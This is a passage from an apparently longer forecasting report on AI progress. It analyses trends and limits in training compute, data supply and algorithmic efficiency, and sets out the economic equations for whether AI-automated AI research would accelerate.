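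The frontier can also accelerate without any company doing so. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. A capability frontier, which records the best model from any company, also bends upwards when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower leader, and then becomes straight again.

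### Why a few models can't settle the shape

The record since the first reasoning models covers about 25 ECI points, or roughly five doublings. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, a curve through the same endpoints would lie about 1.6 points below the straight line at the midpoint. The 90% intervals for individual models near the midpoint are mostly three to five points wide. The 13 models provide more information than one, but most of their scores depend on the same benchmarks, so they can share errors.

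One more model doesn't help much either. Todd thought Mythos was most likely explained by a fluke or an unusually large training run, and added that a single result should barely change the estimated trend. After a year, the paths with doublings 10% shorter and 10% longer would differ by only 0.6 of a doubling, while METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, spans 2.1 doublings. METR also warns that it may skip some models, which limits how many points a forecaster can add.

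After two years, the two paths would be nearly four doublings apart and much easier to distinguish. But the accelerating path would have reached the work-year threshold three months before then.

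## Growth of computing power and data

Capability scores don't yet show whether the trend is changing, but the inputs can show a change earlier because companies plan data centres years ahead. Compute is the best documented input. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

### Spending, better chips and longer runs

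Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more compute per dollar. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The product of the two is 5.2, close to the measured annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

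Higher spending pays for both more chips and more time on them. Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into physical components.

| Component | Growth per year | Approximate share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 27% |

Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% interval for the average growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, and the data stop at the end of 2025.

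Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a run that starts earlier has to use older chips and algorithms. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and starts L years before it. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

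Training runs have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach that limit in about May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster, but that would cost more.

### What outsiders don't know about the newest models

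No reliable public estimates of training compute exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI had limited data on such models after early 2025, according to its May article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In September, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4's level would imply a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check whether one took place. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates put it closer to 10²⁶, a difference equal to 17 months of fivefold annual growth.

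The largest training run may not produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results by expanding reinforcement learning on a smaller model. This approach could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, but OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply it at GPT-4.5's scale.

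Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The trend for the largest training runs, fivefold growth a year, would have multiplied compute by about 56 over that period. A causal forecast that applied this trend to the best models would therefore have attributed gains from better training methods to compute. Epoch AI expected the best models' compute to grow in line with the trend again once reinforcement learning used a large share of the training budget.

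### Final runs, experiments and inference

The fivefold trend covers only final training runs, which produce the released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending rather than FLOP, and experiments often leave chips idle for longer than final runs do.

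Companies also need compute for inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they used only about a twentieth of its total compute. A developer can therefore expand its final runs faster than its total computing power for a while. If total compute tripled each year and the compute used for final runs grew fivefold, the share going to final runs would rise from 5% to 20% in about 2.7 years. This would leave a smaller share for finding better methods and serving the customers who pay for the chips.

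FLOP counts can also understate what the hardware can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. This faster growth may also help reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute to generate attempts at tasks.

### Money, power, chips and construction time

Money may become the tightest limit on growth in computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. It grew faster than the world total, partly because leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that compute and quadruple their share of machines each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years, and after that their compute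 could grow little faster than the world's.

Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require yearly spending on chips and data centres to multiply by about 2.7 each year, even if performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. Epoch AI expected this spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

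Power looked like the first physical limit on training runs in 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that developers could still manage a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 400 times Grok 4's compute. Training compute would reach that level in spring 2029 if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, or in early 2030 if it grew 3.6-fold a year. A single 5-gigawatt site could support such a run. The largest sites are now approaching one gigawatt, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a 5-gigawatt site would exist by late 2028, so power has not yet forced a slowdown.

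The main bottlenecks in AI chip supply in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

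Larger computing projects take longer to complete. A company can rent chips worth a few million dollars almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. These delays accumulate because investors usually want to see returns from one project before they pay for a much larger one. In Epoch AI's example, the delays postpone a trillion-dollar stock of compute from about 2030 to 2035.

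OpenAI's spending does not show this slowdown yet. The example used a growth rate of 2.2 times a year, but OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Forecasting models include few of these limits separately, and trend extrapolation includes none. The compute-based forecasts described by Sarma and colleagues use trends in processing power and hardware investment, so they include money and chip performance but need not include electrical power or construction time. GATE, an economic model of AI investment, calculates how much would be worth spending but does not explicitly include successive construction delays. In one of its results, the optimal choice is to invest $25 trillion immediately, which Epoch AI calls dubious.

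### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

The slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues accepts any path of future compute, so a forecaster can include these limits by supplying a slower path. It starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the algorithmic factor and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

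Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

As before, γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each percent of extra training compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon and OpenAI's research compute each grew at a constant rate up to 2025. If so, γ must also have been constant, and if it stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

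Their rough estimates are 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so each 1% of compute growth gives about 0.89% of horizon growth. The horizon would double every 6.8 months if compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to the long-run trend, and every 13.6 months if compute only doubles each year.

The experiment with Llama and Qwen models tested whether γ is constant. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results. Meta had trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text, so the largest had little for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. A curve in which γ falls as compute grows fitted slightly better. When the forecast uses that curve, a slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two, so the main forecast may understate the slowdown's effect.

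The one-month horizon is delayed by seven years at 80% success, about three years longer than at 50%, because the 80% horizon still needs more doublings to reach one month when the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rose from seven to 14 months, a gap of two and a half doublings between the two horizons would add about a year and a half to the delay at 80%.

The assumption of constant growth now looks weaker. Epoch AI's curve comparison found that growth in time horizons had sped up, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of the last two years measured, so something other than total compute may have contributed to the speedup. In the November 2025 forecast, the simple trend reached a one-month horizon in 2029, which implies a one-week horizon in late 2027 at the earliest. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached one week in September 2026. A slowdown could still halve the growth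 rate, but it would start from a longer horizon and a faster rate.

The model treats compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, so it also rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, whose numbers at OpenAI were growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute might not stop such a loop. If so, the forecast delays hold only until the loop begins.

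### When the text runs out

Training with more compute also requires more data. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would exhaust this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can repeat text, but with diminishing returns. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found almost no loss of performance from up to four passes over the same data. They fitted this law:

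effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is about 15.4. Four passes over the same data are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique data, and ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times as much. The equivalent never exceeds about 16 times the unique data, regardless of the number of passes.

The amount of text a training run needs depends on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. With a ratio of k and C FLOP of training compute, a run needs √(kC/6) tokens. Chinchilla's ratio was 20. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that 240 might suit sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, compared with 115 trillion at Chinchilla's ratio. The table shows the largest run that 300 trillion tokens could support,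 with dates that assume training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level.

| Tokens per parameter | One pass over the text | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP (early 2028) | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP (mid-2029) |
| 240 | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP (mid-2026) | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP (early 2028) |

These dates are too early if reinforcement learning takes much of the compute, because it doesn't use up web text. Training on images, audio and video would also delay the limit.

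A forecaster can represent the limit by holding D, the number of training tokens, constant in the loss formula while model size keeps growing. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, tenfold more compute normally cuts the loss above the floor by about 34%. Once training at Chinchilla's ratio has reached four passes over 300 trillion tokens, the next three tenfold increases in compute would cut it by about 30%, 20% and 11%. These figures extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, but they suggest that a shortage of text would gradually slow the fall in loss. In the slowdown model, this would appear as a falling γ.

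Synthetic data, which AI models write, could ease the shortage but would require more compute. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on it with a model of the same size. If synthetic text were as useful as human text, producing it would add about a third to the compute needed for a training run, equivalent to two months of compute growth. But much of it may be less useful. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which suggests that companies value model-written data. Learning from a stronger model can help a weaker one catch up, but this does not show that the strongest models could improve in the same way.

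Reinforcement learning needs environments, meaning tasks with a way to check the result. A model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, so developers need new, harder ones as it improves. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for this training could grow tenfold every four months, and suggested that the time needed to build environments probably kept it from growing faster. A forecast could assume that useful reinforcement-learning compute grows no faster than the supply of suitable tasks. AI may loosen that limit, since OpenAI's agents can already do some environment building on their own.

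## Algorithmic progress

AI capability grows partly because developers use more chips and data, and partly because they find better ways to use them, so a new model can match an older one with much less compute. Forecasters combine these gains into effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

Suppose a developer uses four times as much physical compute as it did a year ago, and its methods now need only a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. With last year's methods, training an equally capable model would have taken 12 times last year's compute. At that pace, effective compute doubles about every 3.3 months.

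METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) adds to this definition that the team with the old methods gets about three months to adapt them to the larger amount of compute. Deciding when two models perform equally well is harder. Loss doesn't reflect improvements that come after pretraining, such as reasoning, so METR told forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value.

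### What compute does not explain

Forecasters cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as a residual, the growth in capability that remains after subtracting the effect of extra compute. Economists estimate productivity similarly. If a factory has 10% more workers and machines but makes 15% more goods, they attribute the remaining 5% or so to productivity, whatever caused it.

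A residual can therefore contain things that few people would call algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most of it may come from better data. Millidge (2025) makes the same argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* and points to spending on data labelling. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell this work, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He also thinks that Llama 2 probably still knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that knowledge, so a developer that leaves such text out of the training data appears to have found a more efficient algorithm.

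The source of a gain matters for forecasting because it affects how long the gain can continue. Removing useless text from the training data probably helps only once, whereas developers can keep buying or generating new tasks for later training if they have the money.

### Three ways to estimate the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured efficiency from loss. They collected more than 200 results on standard collections of text, from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted the Chinchilla formula with one change. In place of the number of parameters N, they used

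effective N = N × e^(a × years since the base year)

and they did the same for the number of training tokens, with its own rate. The two rates together give the growth in effective compute at a fixed physical budget. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year.

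Their trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The total is an extrapolation, because no pair of models in their data shows a saving as large as 10,000-fold.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper, by Ho and colleagues (2025), used the capability index instead of loss, so its estimate includes improvements made after pretraining. It assumes that

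C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute within the three Llama families, and b represents the quality of the methods. They then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

| Family used to estimate k | k | Δb per year | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
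|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) |

The average k gives about 6 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50. The range is so wide because k affects the result twice. If k is smaller, compute explains less of the past growth, which leaves a larger Δb, and the formula then divides that Δb by the smaller k.

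The third estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper measured how much less compute later models needed to reach the same benchmark scores. The median across groups of models with similar scores was a 16-fold reduction per year, well below the 60 in the title. The author expected about a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

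Some groups began with outliers such as xAI's Grok, but three groups without them still showed gains of 16 to 26 times a year, according to the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*. A more serious objection is that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use extra compute when they answer. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, nevertheless agreed that three times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

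Other estimates are also close to three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about four times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about three derived from the falling prices of open models. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because making a model cheaper to run is different from making one cheaper to train. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

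### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best model's capability at the largest amount of compute in use. The two rates would be equal if every new method saved the same share of compute at every scale.

Unlike the leader, a developer that is catching up knows that the target is achievable and can train on the stronger model's answers. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate excludes models known to have been trained this way, which is one reason to expect it to be lower than MIRI's. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the estimated rate rose from 6× to 9× per year.

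The estimated rate of progress also depends on how performance is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is also a measure of catching up, but the reduction averages a factor of only about 2.5 a year.

A high catch-up rate mainly affects forecasts of how quickly an ability spreads after someone achieves it. Suppose a company has a hundredth of the leader's compute and never buys more. It would match the leader's present model after about 50 months if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, 20 months at 16-fold and 13 months at 60-fold. Forecasters can't tell from these figures when the leader will reach the next threshold.

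### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain in controlled experiments. They used ablation, removing an improvement from a training method and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They compared modern methods with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before the transformer. Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, introduced in 2017.

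In small models, most of the individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from LSTM to transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts models bring the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

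Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The loss above its floor fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, where C is compute. If the transformer's compute rises by a factor of m, the LSTM's must rise by m^(0.093/0.067), or about m^1.39, to match its loss. A tenfold increase for the transformer requires a 24-fold increase for the LSTM, so the transformer's compute advantage grows 2.4-fold. The fitted advantage was 7.9 times at a high loss and 29 times at a lower one. Removing several improvements made since 2017 changed the transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so they helped by similar factors at every size tested.

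Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a much larger total.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

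This accounts for most of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is nearly five orders of magnitude larger than the one used to train it. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Researchers have also done little to find the best settings for large LSTMs. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is at the frontier. They also cover methods only up to 2023, which excludes reasoning models.

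If the result holds, anyone who measures algorithmic progress against an old design will find progress even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant at twice the transformer's.

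Small developers would have gained far less from the same inventions. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain computer chips would make in ten years if their performance doubled every two years.

### Two formulas with the same past

The usual formula for effective compute leaves no room for gains that depend on scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues write it as

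C = A × T

where C is now an index of capability proportional to effective compute, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. They contrast it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, further improvements have no effect until the developer has more compute.

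| | T | A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold again | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute grows tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the alternative formula, the third row represents a year in which research succeeded but had no visible result. In the fourth row, capability rises a hundredfold when compute rises tenfold. A forecaster who calculated A in the usual way, as C ÷ T, would record no algorithmic progress in the third row and a tenfold gain in the fourth, even though the progress occurred in the third row and not the fourth.

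The two formulas also agree whenever A and T are equal. If both had grown from 10 to 100 to 1,000, each formula would give 100, then 10,000, then 1,000,000, and nobody could tell from those years' data which was right. Economists call this an identification problem. The historical data have much the same problem, because developers increased compute and adopted better algorithms in the same years. We therefore can't tell from the data what would happen if only one of these trends continued. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this made it hard to separate the two contributions. Whitfill later argued, in work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that correcting for the overlap might cut the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

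Estimating k from models trained by the same method, as in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, helps separate them, but it assumes that k stays the same as methods change. If newer methods benefit more from extra compute, k rises over time. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the overlap by varying one thing at a time, though only in tiny models. The most direct test would be to train models with both old and new methods at frontier scale, but few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model they expected to perform poorly.

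Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. The claim seems fair for the change from LSTM to transformer, but it doesn't make the extreme alternative right. As the appendix points out, researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. They had little reason to look for others. A laboratory that didn't expect to get more chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of response directed technical change.

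### What each reading does to a date

Suppose a threshold lies at 1,000 times today's effective compute, and physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it takes 33 months to reach the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it takes 26 months. The low end of the *Rosetta Stone* range, a factor of 1 (no improvement), gives 60 months, and the high end, a factor of 50 a year, gives 16 months.

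These differences largely disappear if the forecaster extends the trend of a capability index, because the index already reflects both compute growth and efficiency gains. How much each contributed in the past starts to matter when compute growth slows. The next table keeps the thousandfold threshold and an efficiency gain of 3 times a year under present conditions. In the last column, that gain falls in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

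| Growth of physical compute | Algorithms improve independently | Algorithmic gains depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 33 months | 33 months |
| 2 times a year | 46 months | 67 months |
| None | 75 months | Never |

The middle row of the last column matches the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, but for a different reason. In their model, researchers discover less because they run short of compute for experiments. Here they may discover just as much, but the final training run is too small to benefit. A company could solve the shortage of compute for experiments by moving chips from final runs, but this would make the final runs even smaller.

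The *Rosetta Stone* paper gives a less extreme figure for the bottom row. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. At that rate, a gain the size of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take nearly two years instead of one. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year implies a time between just over one year and more than five. The whole range assumes that methods help equally at every scale.

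## AI that speeds up AI research

In the models so far, better methods arrive either at a fixed pace or at a pace tied to compute. The pace may also depend on AI, which now does part of the research that finds those methods. Better methods produce better AI, which finds the next methods sooner. Forecasters use a short equation from the economics of research to work out under what conditions this loop keeps speeding up or fades.

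### The feedback equation

The usual starting point is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and k is a constant. R is the research input, meaning the work of people and AI and the experiments they run. λ measures how much doing more research at the same time helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the input raises the pace by only 52%, because some extra researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace by 29%, so with constant research input each doubling would take 41% longer than the last. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation for their compute slowdown, with experimental compute as the only research input.

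Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and assume that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The table shows growth for three values of r, each with a first doubling that takes six months.

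| | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | r = 1 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |

With r at 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 90 months. Software can't improve without limit, so the equation must fail before then.

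An r below 1 does not rule out a long acceleration, because companies also keep buying chips on which to run AI researchers. If R is proportional to A × C, where C is the compute available for research, growth eventually settles at

growth of A = r/(1 − r) × growth of C

If r is 0.8 and compute doubles every year, efficiency would eventually grow 16-fold a year. If AI added nothing to research and R grew only with compute, efficiency would grow 1.7-fold a year. Moving from the slower rate to the faster one would take several years, during which progress would accelerate. Forecasters therefore can't conclude from an acceleration that r is above 1.

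### Human judgement and scarce compute

AI doesn't yet do all the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but as much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. If a share h of a researcher's work has to stay human and AI speeds up the rest by a factor s, the researcher's output rises by

uplift = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

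If people still do a fifth of the work, a fourfold speed-up on the rest gives an uplift of 2.5, and a sixteenfold speed-up gives 4. The uplift cannot exceed 5 unless AI takes over some of the remaining fifth. Under this limit, a loop with r above 1 would speed up at first and slow down later, because each doubling of efficiency would add less research while still making the next idea harder to find.

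By the same arithmetic, AI can speed up research a good deal without replacing researchers. METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Experiments are harder to speed up because they need chips. In Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to argue against METR, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI multiplies labour while compute stays fixed, only the labour term grows, so the loop accelerates only if 0.55 × r is above 1. That requires r, measured from a period when labour and compute grew together, to exceed about 1.8.

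Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit. A more general version is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, E is experimental compute and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is close to zero, R is simply √(L × E). The more negative ρ is, the sooner a shortage of one input makes more of the other useless. The table shows how many times research input rises when labour grows and compute doesn't.

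| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first three rows give similar results at ten times the labour but differ by a factor of more than six at a thousand times. A company whose researchers have become a few times as productive could therefore see little sign of a compute bottleneck that would later stop the loop.

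### Estimates of r

A forecaster can estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input, both on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency triples each year while research input grows 2.5-fold, r is 1.2. If input instead grows fourfold, as OpenAI's total compute has, r is 0.8. If efficiency grows sixfold, the figure from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and input grows 2.5-fold, r is almost 2. The uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore carries over directly to r, which could be above or below 1.

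Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to avoid some of these problems by studying other kinds of software. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Their estimates for several other fields, including computer vision, were above 1 but relied on poorer data about research input. Whitfill and colleagues used 0.95 for the same ratio in their slowdown model. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that r for AI software is probably above 1.

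Most such estimates come from years when compute was growing. If some efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, a company limited to its current chips would face a lower r than the historical one.

The data on how well labour can replace compute are no clearer. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour readily replaced compute, which would allow the feedback loop to continue. In a second model, which measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the leading models of the day, labour and compute could hardly replace each other.

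The dispute is over whether useful experiments have to be large. If they do, cheap AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Otherwise, they could run many small experiments, design them better and stop the bad ones early. Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for small experiments, because they could see the transformer's growing advantage in models of at most 29 million parameters. But they already knew the transformer was the better design, whereas a laboratory has to pick the best design from many candidates before anyone has trained it at full size.

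### From a faster researcher to faster progress

Claims about how much AI helps research often confuse three quantities. The first is how much faster a person finishes a particular task. The second is research uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' overall output. The third is how much faster the models improve, and this is the one that changes a forecast date.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company has a fourfold uplift from AI if it would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose all AI assistance and have its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Someone who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day on other things falls well short of that. The article describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's AI gives a fourfold uplift, although Anthropic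 had reported a figure of that size for Claude Mythos Preview.

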